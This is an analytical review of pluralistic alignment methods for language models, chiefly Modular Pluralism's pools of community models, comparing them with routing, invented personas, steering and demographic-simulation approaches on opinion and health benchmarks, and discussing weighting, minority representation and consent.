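The researchers began with Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained six versions of it with low-rank adapters, using the left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and Reddit corpora that Feng, Park and colleagues had assembled in 2023. Given a question q, each community model cᵢ writes a comment of up to 512 tokens:

mᵢ = cᵢ(q)

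The large model then uses the comments in one of three ways, depending on the kind of pluralism the developer wants.

For Overton pluralism, it reads all six comments and combines them into one reply:

response = LLM(q | m₁, …, m₆)

In one example, about taking down the anonymous forum 4chan, one community model generated a warning that users would move to more hidden sites, and another generated a comment emphasizing the owners' right to decide what appears on their platform. The final reply included both points.

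For steerable pluralism, the large model chooses the comment that best reflects the requested attribute a, and answers with that comment in its prompt:

m = select(m₁, …, m₆ | q, a)

response = LLM(q | m, a)

For distributional pluralism, it answers the question six times, seeing a different comment each time. This gives six distributions, dᵢ, which the system averages using weights that add up to one:

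dᵢ = LLM(q | mᵢ)

d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Post-trained models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, and averaging counteracts this. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 100% with each of four comments and 0% with each of two others, equal weights give "yes" a probability of 67%. On OpinionQA, the entropy of ChatGPT's answers, a measure of how widely they spread, rose from 0.40 to 0.71.

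Some of the benefit may come from this spreading alone. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) adjusted the temperature of Llama 3.2 1B, which flattens or sharpens a distribution without changing the order of the options. This reduced the average Wasserstein distance from the survey answers in OpinionQA from 0.22 to 0.17. Training directly on survey distributions reduced it to 0.13 on new questions, so adjusting the temperature alone achieved more than half of that improvement. *Modular Pluralism* has no baseline with an adjusted temperature. Flattening can't explain every gain, though, because the pool hardly changed the entropy of the base model davinci-002.

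### Who sets the weights

Suppose that a pool has only three models, and that the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 after the left-wing comment, 0.5 after the centrist one and 0.2 after the right-wing one. Two people might choose different weights:

| | Left | Centre | Right | Combined "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| First set of weights | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
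| Second set of weights | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The first result is 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.50, and the second is 0.36 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.53. Halving the centre's weight changes the result by only 0.03 because the left and right probabilities are equally far from 0.5. The combined figure is 0.5 + 0.3 × (left weight − right weight), so moving weight equally from the centre to both sides would not change it.

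An inaccurate community model can matter more than the weights. If 35% of the right would actually say "yes", rather than the 20% its model predicts, the first set of weights should give 0.545, and the system's answer is 4.5 percentage points too low. Jo criticises the method for assuming that each community model represents its population well, which is hard to test.

*Modular Pluralism* suggests basing the weights on the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but by default it weights all the community models equally. Party registration also fits this pool poorly, because the pool divides text by slant and source. There is no register of how many people share the views of left-leaning Reddit, for example. The operator therefore has to choose the weights, and a user who sees only the final percentages can't tell what the operator assumed about the size of each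 group.

*Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) instead learns the weights from data. A small network calculates them separately for each input, since some parts of a population may matter more on some subjects. This reduces the operator's discretion, but the learned weights need not match each group's share of the population. In the invented example, if 60% of the public said "yes", weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 would reproduce that figure even if the left and right were equally large and the real problem was that the models underestimated support.

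### Gains by attribute

The OpinionQA test uses the steerable mode and counts how often the model's answer matches each group's most common answer. The researchers compared Modular Pluralism with three baselines: the unmodified model, a prompt that names the group and asks for diverse perspectives, and a method that routes each question to a single community model. The table shows the results for the post-trained models, with each gain measured against the best baseline for that attribute.

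| Attribute | Llama 2 13B with pool | Gain | ChatGPT with pool | Gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 54.1% | +14.4% | 54.0% | +11.3% | +12.9% |
| Ideology | 47.1% | +3.1% | 54.6% | +8.5% | +5.8% |
| Religion | 46.7% | +10.7% | 55.9% | +2.4% | +6.5% |
| Race | 46.6% | −1.9% | 59.1% | +7.5% | +2.8% |
| Education | 52.9% | +8.2% | 55.0% | +3.2% | +5.7% |
| Income | 47.4% | +10.5% | 55.1% | +3.0% | +6.7% |
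| Region | 50.4% | +2.0% | 58.2% | +9.4% | +5.7% |
| Sex | 49.8% | +5.5% | 58.6% | +10.4% | +7.9% |
| Overall | 50.8% | +11.4% | 56.4% | +6.2% | +8.8% |

For party, Llama's score rose from 47.3% with its best baseline to 54.1% with the pool, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or 14.4% in relative terms. ChatGPT's rose from 48.5% to 54.0%, a gain of 5.5 points, or 11.3%. *Modular Pluralism* reports average relative gains of 12.8% for party and 8.9% overall, and the small differences from the table are probably due to rounding. Even with the pool, both models failed to choose the group's most common answer on nearly half of the party questions.

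### Whether political text explains the gain for party

The researchers point out that gains were largest for party and that they had trained the community models on political text. They infer that adding models for other communities could close other gaps.

On average, ideology gained less than half as much as party, and less than sex, income and religion, which the corpora don't target. If political text were the reason for party's gain, ideology should have gained at least as much, since the corpora are sorted into left, centre and right. Ideology may have gained less because the survey divides it into five steps, while the pool has only three political positions. The same left-leaning comment may therefore have to serve for both liberals and very liberal people. The paper gives only one score per attribute, so it doesn't show whether the ideological extremes did worse.

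The choice of baseline also helps party look exceptional. Because naming the group improved ChatGPT's score only for party, its best baseline for the other seven attributes was the unmodified model. Modular Pluralism's own prompt names the group, so the closest comparison is with the other prompt that does. The gains over that prompt are:

| Attribute | Llama 2 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Party | +14.4% | +11.3% |
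| Ideology | +3.1% | +9.4% |
| Income | +15.9% | +20.0% |
| Sex | +5.5% | +22.3% |

On this comparison, income gains more than party in both models, and ChatGPT's two smallest gains of the eight are for ideology and party. That prompt's instruction to reflect diverse perspectives may have lowered its scores, but the claim that the pool helps party most still depends on the baseline.

Men and women mostly agree, so a system can't gain much by distinguishing between them. Yet ChatGPT's score for sex rose by 5.5 points over its best baseline, as much as its score for party did. Another possible explanation for the gains is that the comments brought its answers closer to American opinion in general, either because they came from models trained on American news and Reddit or because any relevant discussion helps. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking that steering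 leaves answers largely unchanged on questions where groups barely differ.

Testing a pool of six copies of Mistral without the community training would distinguish between these possibilities, but the researchers didn't do this. The training may have changed the community models very little, since it was a single pass over each corpus at a learning rate of 0.000001, roughly a hundredth of the rate developers commonly use for low-rank adapters. In the paper's example about putting an injured animal out of its misery, all six comments accept euthanasia in at least some cases.

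### Why routing to one model did worse

In the routing baseline, the large model reads a description of each community model and picks only one to write a comment. With this method, the post-trained models averaged 40.3% (Llama) and 46.0% (ChatGPT) on OpinionQA. These scores were about ten points below Modular Pluralism and also below those of the same models used alone.

The steerable mode also puts only one comment in the final prompt, so the number of comments can't explain the gap. Modular Pluralism chooses a comment after reading the candidates, while routing selects a model from its description without knowing whether its comment will be useful. For example, a right-leaning news model might answer a question about school funding by summarizing the debate and saying little about what conservatives want.

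The comparison may also have been unfair to routing. The paper describes prompts that named the group for Modular Pluralism and for the prompting baseline, but it doesn't mention naming the group for routing. Without the group's name, the large model would have no basis for choosing different community models for Democrats and Republicans.

Routing can work well on other tasks. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 ways of combining models on subjects such as mathematics, coding and safety. With three general-purpose models, routing by description averaged 0.649, compared with 0.582 for the best single model. Knowledge Card, an earlier method in which every model writes background information for one model to use, averaged 0.534. Its design resembles Modular Pluralism's, but most of *MoCo*'s tasks have correct answers, so a misleading paragraph can do more harm than in a summary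 of opinions. As the pool grew from two models to 16, however, routing improved less than methods in which models exchange text.

### How much of the comments reaches the answer

The large model could ignore the comments or replace them with its own views. To check for this, the researchers used a program that judges whether one text implies another. They counted a comment as covered if it implied at least one sentence of the final reply.

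On average, the replies covered 51.2% of the comments. Coverage was higher for the Reddit models (57.7%) than for the news models (44.7%). The researchers suggest this is because social media offers more unusual views. They found no significant bias against any political side. About a third of the sentences in the replies (33.8%) didn't follow from any comment, so the large model added them itself.

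One matching sentence is a low bar for a comment that may run to several hundred words. A reply that calls euthanasia a difficult decision would match most of the comments on the injured animal, even if it left out everything distinctive in them. Coverage also doesn't show that a comment represents its community. In that example, the objection that every living creature has a right to live came from the large model, though a reader might reasonably assume that one of the communities had raised it.

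The quality of the summary also depends on the large model. The researchers measured the share of relevant values, such as free speech in the 4chan example, that each reply covered. Adding the pool raised coverage from 19.3% to 36.3% for Llama 2 70B but lowered it from 16.8% to 15.0% for the 7B version. A small model may be unable to combine six passages without losing most of their content.

### Computing cost

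*Modular Pluralism* estimates that the pool adds 10.4% to the computing cost of GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, so the calculation uses the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3 model instead:

(6 × 7) / 405 = 10.4%

For steerable pluralism, the large model chooses among comments that all six community models have already written, so the estimate should stay near 10.4%. The lower estimate of 7 / 405, or 1.7%, assumes that only the best-fitting community model has to run, as it would with routing.

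Both figures also leave out the extra work for the large model, which has to read up to 3,072 additional tokens to write a summary and answer six times in the distributional mode. The relative overhead is also much higher when the main model is small. The six community models have 42 billion parameters in total, more than three times as many as Llama 2 13B. The relative overhead is therefore lowest when the pool writes comments for a very large model to summarise.

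### Newer systems with the same design

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rebuilt the system with Qwen3-14B as the large model but kept Mistral 7B for the six community models. They measured how well replies covered a set of reference perspectives on everyday moral situations. The rebuilt system scored 39.2, the same as GPT-5.4 with a prompt asking for several perspectives.

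The rebuilt system scored 0.318 on political questions, below GPT-5.4's 0.376, even though its community models were trained on political text. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.343 with a similar prompt, and 0.387 after Fu and colleagues trained it to produce varied perspectives by itself. A single small model can therefore do better than this pool at presenting a range of political views. The results don't show whether the pool helped Qwen3-14B, because there is no score for that model alone.

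Other systems also collect comments but replace the community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) has one model write from several roles. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses activation steering. It chooses the six values most relevant to a question from a list of 31 that includes tradition, fairness and honour. It then steers a model toward each value to write one comment for each, and a main model combines the comments as in Modular Pluralism. This makes it easy to add a value, but a comment steered toward "tradition" doesn't come from the writing of any particular community.

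An experiment with VISPA supports the suspicion that having several comments matters more than who wrote them. On health questions, Llama 2 7B covered 20.8% of the relevant values alone and 35.9% with comments based on the six chosen values. Comments based on six random values raised coverage to 34.0%, which is nearly 90% of the same improvement. For Qwen 2.5 7B, random values did slightly better than chosen ones. Choosing the values mattered more when the task was to match a distribution of answers.

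*CuMA* (2026) moves the pool inside a single model. It trains several low-rank adapters and uses a person's demographic traits to decide how strongly each one affects the output:

h′ = W₀h + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢh

Here h is the model's activation at a given layer, W₀ contains the original weights, BᵢAᵢ is the correction from adapter i, and gᵢ is the weight given to that correction. Most gᵢ are zero for any one person, which keeps conflicting cultural values in separate adapters. The model doesn't write and read six comments, so it should need less computation to answer. But without the comments, a user can't read what each adapter contributed or notice that one has misrepresented a group.

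## Whether community models help underrepresented groups

The main argument for a pool of community models is that a developer can add a missing group without retraining the large model. Whether this helps depends partly on what "underrepresented" means. The word can mean that a group wrote little of the training text, that a model's answers differ from the group's survey answers, or that the group is a small share of the population.

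These problems don't always occur together. In Suh and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B's answers were further from those of Americans with postgraduate degrees (a Wasserstein distance of 0.174) than from those of high-school graduates (0.144), even though postgraduates are probably well represented in published text. The model also matched people aged 65 and over, a large group, less closely (0.195) than people aged 30 to 49 (0.151).

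A group's small size should limit its influence when a model reproduces a country's spread of opinion, but it shouldn't matter when a user asks what the group itself believes. In the national case, a group with 1% of the population should get 1% of the weight, so even a perfect community model for that group could move the national figure by at most one percentage point.

### Adding an Asian or an African model

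The best evidence for adding a model for a missing group comes from *Modular Pluralism*. The default pool had six political models. The researchers also trained one model per continent on CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural norms. They then added either the Asian or the African model to the pool and tested the system on GlobalOpinionQA.

The African model reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance to survey answers in Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, and the Asian model reduced it in Japan and India by 5.2%. The match with unrelated countries held steady. This suggests that the content of the new comments mattered, because a seventh comment of any kind would have spread out the answers for every country.

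Equal weighting limits both the benefit and the possible harm. A seventh model counts for one-seventh of the result:

new answer = (6/7) × old average + (1/7) × answer given the new comment

Suppose 30% of Nigerians would answer "yes" to a question, the old pool gives 70%, and the large model gives 30% after reading the African model's comment. The new average is 64%, still more than twice the true figure. Giving the African model more weight on questions about Nigeria would help, but the operator would have to choose weights for every country.

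The default pool also helped some countries more than others. *Modular Pluralism* reports that distance fell by an average of 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria, and attributes the difference to the pool's Western text. These averages combine Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT, before and after post-training. The table shows the post-trained versions separately.

| Country | Llama 2 13B alone | With pool | Reduction | ChatGPT alone | With pool | Reduction |
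|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.294 | 0.228 | 22% | 0.408 | 0.288 | 29% |
| France | 0.305 | 0.247 | 19% | 0.415 | 0.297 | 28% |
| Germany | 0.306 | 0.262 | 14% | 0.408 | 0.292 | 28% |
| Japan | 0.311 | 0.282 | 9% | 0.433 | 0.322 | 26% |
| India | 0.328 | 0.310 | 5% | 0.433 | 0.290 | 33% |
| Argentina | 0.299 | 0.290 | 3% | 0.437 | 0.310 | 29% |
| Nigeria | 0.324 | 0.311 | 4% | 0.423 | 0.321 | 24% |

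Western text could plausibly explain Llama's results but not ChatGPT's, because India gained more than the United States with ChatGPT. Averaging spreads out ChatGPT's one-sided answers, which helps in any country where people disagree. With the base version of Llama 2 13B, the pool worsened the match with Nigerians' answers, raising the distance from 0.274 to 0.296. Even if the African model cut the post-trained version's distance by 6.7%, to 0.290, the result would be further from Nigerians' answers than the base model alone.

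The researchers also tried replacing the six political models with the cultural ones, and using both sets together. Lower scores are better on both tests:

| Pool | World survey, Llama | World survey, ChatGPT | US survey, Llama | US survey, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political models | 0.299 | 0.316 | 0.275 | 0.346 |
| Cultural models | 0.319 | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.475 |
| Both | 0.277 | 0.300 | 0.417 | 0.470 |

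The cultural models alone did slightly worse than the American political ones even on the world survey, though using both sets together worked best there. On OpinionQA, the US survey, adding the cultural models hurt results about as much as replacing the political models with them. In that test the large model has to choose a single comment, and each irrelevant comment gives it another chance to choose badly. Adding models for every missing group could therefore make results worse for the groups already covered, unless the large model gets better at choosing.

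### Health questions

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, tested the pool on health, where religion and culture often influence opinions. Their dataset contains about 13,600 situations, such as refusing a vaccine, and 5,200 multiple-choice questions, which they selected from earlier collections with help from a language model. People checked a tenth of the items and judged 80% of those to be about health.

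For some of the situations, the researchers measured what share of the relevant values each reply covered. Across eight post-trained models, the average was 26.1% for the model alone, 30.5% with a prompt asking for diverse perspectives, and 20.1% with the pool, and the prompt scored higher than the pool for every model. Length may explain part of the gap, since ChatGPT's replies averaged five sentences with the pool and nearly 12 with the prompt, and a longer reply has more chances to mention a value.

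Together, the six community models' comments covered 47.8% of the values, but the large models' summaries of those comments covered less than half as much. A group's view can therefore be missing from the reply even when its community model's comment included it.

The pool also did worse than the unaided model and the plain prompt when the task was to reflect a particular value or group. It did relatively well at matching distributions of answers and was sometimes the best method. Using the cultural models instead of the political ones changed the coverage of values very little. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 15.2% to 17.6%, and Gemma 7B's hardly changed.

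### Invented roles

A developer doesn't need text from each community if a language model can invent the missing perspectives. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* describes a system in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, invents six people for each situation, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the outcome. For example, a "Public Health Steward" values collective wellbeing and reasons as a utilitarian. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, writes a comment for each person, and the main model uses these comments as it would use those from the pool.

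On the VITAL situations, the invented roles covered more values than the pool with all seven main models tested. The largest gain was with Qwen2.5 7B, where coverage rose from 22.3% to 44.3%. The paper doesn't compare the roles with a plain prompt for diverse perspectives, but in scores that Shetty and colleagues report on the same test, that prompt beat the roles with four of the seven models. With Gemma 7B and ChatGPT, even the unaided model beat the roles.

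The roles' advantage over the pool may also come partly from the newer model that wrote the comments. Shetty and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using Mistral 7B for both. Six roles played by the ordinary model covered 44.2% of the values, while the six versions trained on community text covered 47.8%. Community training therefore added 3.6 points, although GPT-4o had chosen the roles to suit each situation. Ten roles covered 49.4%.

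The small models that Fu and colleagues trained to write several perspectives also need no community text, and one of them scored 19.1% higher than the pool on everyday moral situations. But a model can cover more values without representing more people. A perspective such as "Public Health Steward" doesn't correspond to a community, so there are no survey answers to check its comments against.

### Building a population from statistics

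In September 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, proposed a method that uses population statistics in place of community text. Given a survey question and a country, it works as follows:

1. A language model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity matters to the question. Age and gender always count.
2. The system combines the attributes into groups, such as women over 65 with a university degree. It estimates each group's share of the population by multiplying the national shares of its attributes.
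3. It removes impossible groups, and a language model removes those it considers implausible.
4. Mistral 7B writes a persona for each remaining group, then several different perspectives on the question that people in the group might hold.
5. The main model predicts a distribution of answers for each perspective. The system averages these distributions within each group, then across groups.

The researchers tested the method on all 28,763 combinations of question and country in GlobalOpinionQA. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance to the survey answers.

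| Main model | Prompt naming the country | Community pool | Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

The new method's distance was 8.4–26.4% lower than the pool's, a range that includes a separate test on health questions. With Mistral 7B, the new method did better than the pool in high-, medium- and low-resource countries, and the pool did slightly worse than the simple prompt.

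The test favours methods that average many answers. Wu and colleagues read each distribution at a temperature of 0.1, which sharpens it so much that a model leaning 60/40 toward one option appears to lean 98/2. Their method restores some of the spread by averaging over about 32 groups per question, but the simple prompt involves no averaging. A comparison at a normal temperature would show how much of their method's advantage comes from the demographic groups.

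There is some evidence that the groups matter. The researchers used individual survey records to check 79% of the groups against real people with the same attributes. The remaining groups were in 17 countries without public records. With Qwen2.5 7B, writing several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the distance to the real people's answers by 29.9%.

The final average gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. In the tests, this did slightly better than weighting by population, by at most 0.008 on GlobalOpinionQA, probably because the predictions were less accurate for larger groups and weighting by size gave the worst predictions more influence. But equal weighting can distort the national result. Suppose that 70% of a religious majority and 20% of a minority would answer "yes", and that the minority makes up a tenth of the population. Equal weighting gives a national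 figure of 45%, when the true figure is 65%. Wu and colleagues caution that equal weighting is not a general rule of fairness.

The method's attributes don't include party or ideology, so it may represent a religious minority but miss a political minority whose members resemble everyone else in age, education and religion.

### Small online communities

National surveys cover few small communities, so *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses Reddit, where votes show which comments a community likes. The benchmark has 12,149 items from 6,919 communities. A model reads a profile of the community, a post and an average of four comments, and has to choose the one the community preferred.

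DeepSeek-V3, the best of 17 models, was right 40.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 38.6% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.6%. Guessing would score about 25%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei connect this to the smaller amount of data available on such communities. Noisy votes could also contribute. In a small community, a handful of people can decide which comment wins, so even a model that perfectly captured the community's preferences would often be wrong. Repeating the test on small and large communities with similar numbers of votes per post would separate the two explanations.

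High scores can also mislead, because a model can identify a community without having learned what its members disagree about. In another task, models had to identify a community from a post, its comments and the distribution of votes. Without the vote distribution, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 94%, so they were mostly recognising the subject or the wording.

### The groups with the least text

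A community model needs text from its community, so it is often hardest to build one for the groups that need it most. *Modular Pluralism* reuses existing text collections and acknowledges that gathering community text on a large scale may be difficult.

Minimum data requirements can exclude small groups. For *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) trained five models on 447,778 speeches from the British Parliament. They left out every affiliation with fewer than 1,000 speeches to keep the training stable, which reduced the number of affiliations from 28 to 11. Conservative and Labour members gave 83% of the remaining speeches.

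When a group has written little text, a model can be trained on survey answers instead. Suh and colleagues gave every group the same number of training examples, however much its members write. The training even helped with an age group it had left out, Americans aged 18 to 29, for whom Llama 2 7B's distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096. Wu and colleagues compared their own method with training on real survey distributions. On new questions, the survey training reduced Mistral 7B's distance to 0.217, compared with 0.292 for their method, but it did worse than their method with the other three models.

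Surveys also reach few members of small groups. In Suh and colleagues' data, the error from sampling alone was 0.043 for people who hadn't finished high school and 0.013 for people aged 65 and over. For a very small group, a survey would have to recruit extra members before its answers could train or test a model reliably.

When a group has too little text for training, a developer can put the text in the prompt. Lin and Wei found that models matched communities better when the prompt contained the communities' conversations rather than a summary. This works with a few pages of text, but someone still has to find pages that reflect the group's disagreements as well as its most popular opinions.

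### Whether political minorities benefit

Parties on the political fringe do seem to be poorly covered in one sense. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predict parties' manifestos and speeches. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P)

Here P is the probability the model gives the whole text, and L is the text's length in tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. A higher perplexity means the text is harder to predict.

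The researchers used a related measure to compare five families of parties across ten languages and turned the results into a score from 0 (hardest to predict in every language) to 4 (easiest in every language). If no family had an advantage, each would score 2. For the Llama 3.1 70B base model, social democrats scored 3.3, conservatives 2.4, other left-wing parties 2.1, liberals 1.8 and nationalists 0.4. The scores hardly changed after post-training, so the differences probably come from pre-training.

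Lerner and Yvon consider such differences in prediction unfair, but text can be hard to predict because its style varies rather than because a corpus contains little of it. The same base model predicted Portuguese parliamentary speeches by the far-right party Chega worse than those by the Socialists, but it did worst on Livre, a small green party. A model that predicts a party's speeches badly can still describe its policies accurately.

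Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, come closest to testing small parties directly. They trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B on speeches by five political groups in the European Parliament, then gave each copy 22 statements from a voting advice application. The copies for the Greens, the radical left and the far right were each trained on 6,400 to 7,000 speeches and came close to their groups' positions. The copy for the centre-right European People's Party matched its group worst, though it was trained on 25,455 speeches.

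Coherence therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text, at least once a group has several thousand speeches. The People's Party contains a wide range of opinions, and even people find its positions hard to guess. Chalkidis and Brandl tried to predict German parties' answers themselves, and were right 90% of the time for the Greens but 75% for the Christian Democrats, who belong to the People's Party. The models' answers often contradicted their explanations, so the researchers placed the models partly by their own reading of the explanations.

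The British study is a less direct test, because each of its models learned from all 11 affiliations at once and the prompt named the one to imitate. Koniaris and colleagues scored each generated speech by its similarity to that affiliation's average speech. Scores for small affiliations varied more between models, but affiliations didn't differ statistically significantly in how hard they were to imitate. One model did especially well on the bishops in the House of Lords, a small group with a distinctive way of speaking. That result may reflect the bishops' vocabulary more than their opinions.

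Neither study used a pool of community models. Suh and colleagues tested *Modular Pluralism*'s pool on 22 American groups, including parties and ideologies. The pool predicted a group's most common answer 44.4% of the time, compared with 27.3% for prompting alone. But its average Wasserstein distance was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 from giving every option the same probability. These results are averages over all the groups, so they don't show whether the pool was more or less accurate for political minorities than for the other groups.

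*Modular Pluralism* added models for Africa and Asia to an existing pool, but none of these experiments did the same for a small political movement. Researchers could test this directly by adding a seventh model trained on, for example, libertarian text, and comparing the results with those from adding a copy of a model already in the pool. Political minorities would benefit as cultural ones did if the libertarian model, but not the copy, brought the answers closer to those of libertarians in a survey, and other groups' results stayed the same.

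### People who belong to several groups

Averaging the models of two communities may misrepresent people who belong to both, such as Black conservatives. Suppose 30% of Black Americans and 80% of conservatives support a policy. The average is 55%, but support among Black conservatives could be 40% or 90%. Training a separate model for every combination soon becomes impractical. Five ideologies, five racial groups and six religions make 150 combinations, and the rarest would have almost no text to train on.

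Wu and colleagues' method can construct such combinations without text, but it assumes that the attributes are unrelated. If half of a country's adults are over 45 and a fifth belong to a certain religion, the method estimates that a tenth fit both descriptions. If most members of that religion are over 45, the true share could be nearly a fifth. The researchers also warn that the language model that removes implausible groups may delete real minorities. People with unusual combinations of traits are the most likely to be removed.

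### Consent, stereotypes and hateful communities

A community model can also misrepresent the people whose writing it was trained on, and they may never have agreed to that use. Members of parliament speak on the public record as representatives of their parties. Reddit users also post publicly, but mostly to talk to each other, and their posts don't give a company permission to present a model as the voice of their community. Few communities have anyone with the authority to give that permission.

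Developers can reply that general models already learn from the same posts, and that leaving a group out of the pool also misrepresents it. That is a reason to include the group, but not to skip consulting its members. Wu and colleagues recommend that affected communities help review such systems, and say that generated opinions shouldn't replace surveys or consultation. Members could also catch errors that a survey score doesn't show, such as an answer that is right on average but insultingly worded.

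*Modular Pluralism* warns that a badly designed pool may reinforce stereotypes. The risk is greater when one model covers a whole continent, because its comments can't reflect the differences between Nigeria and Kenya, or within either country. Popular posts add to the problem because they are likely to express what most forum members already agree on. Lin and Wei built their community profiles from each forum's 50 most upvoted posts. Invented personas avoid this bias toward popular views but rely on whatever stereotypes the language model has learned.

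A developer who can add a neglected community to the system can also add a hateful one. *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that someone could train a community model on hateful posts, and asks users to make sure that nobody has engineered the system's models for malicious purposes. This safeguard is weak because a model trained on an ordinary racist forum could be harmful even if nobody intended it to be.

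Excluding communities also has drawbacks. Nationalist parties have many voters, and their texts are already the hardest for models to predict. Filtering out all their writing would make the models less accurate about those voters, most of whose opinions concern ordinary subjects such as taxes and pensions. Whether to exclude a community depends on how the model will be used. A researcher simulating a survey on immigration needs a model that reproduces hostile answers as often as people give them, while a public chatbot can describe the same opinions without writing in the voice of those who hold them.
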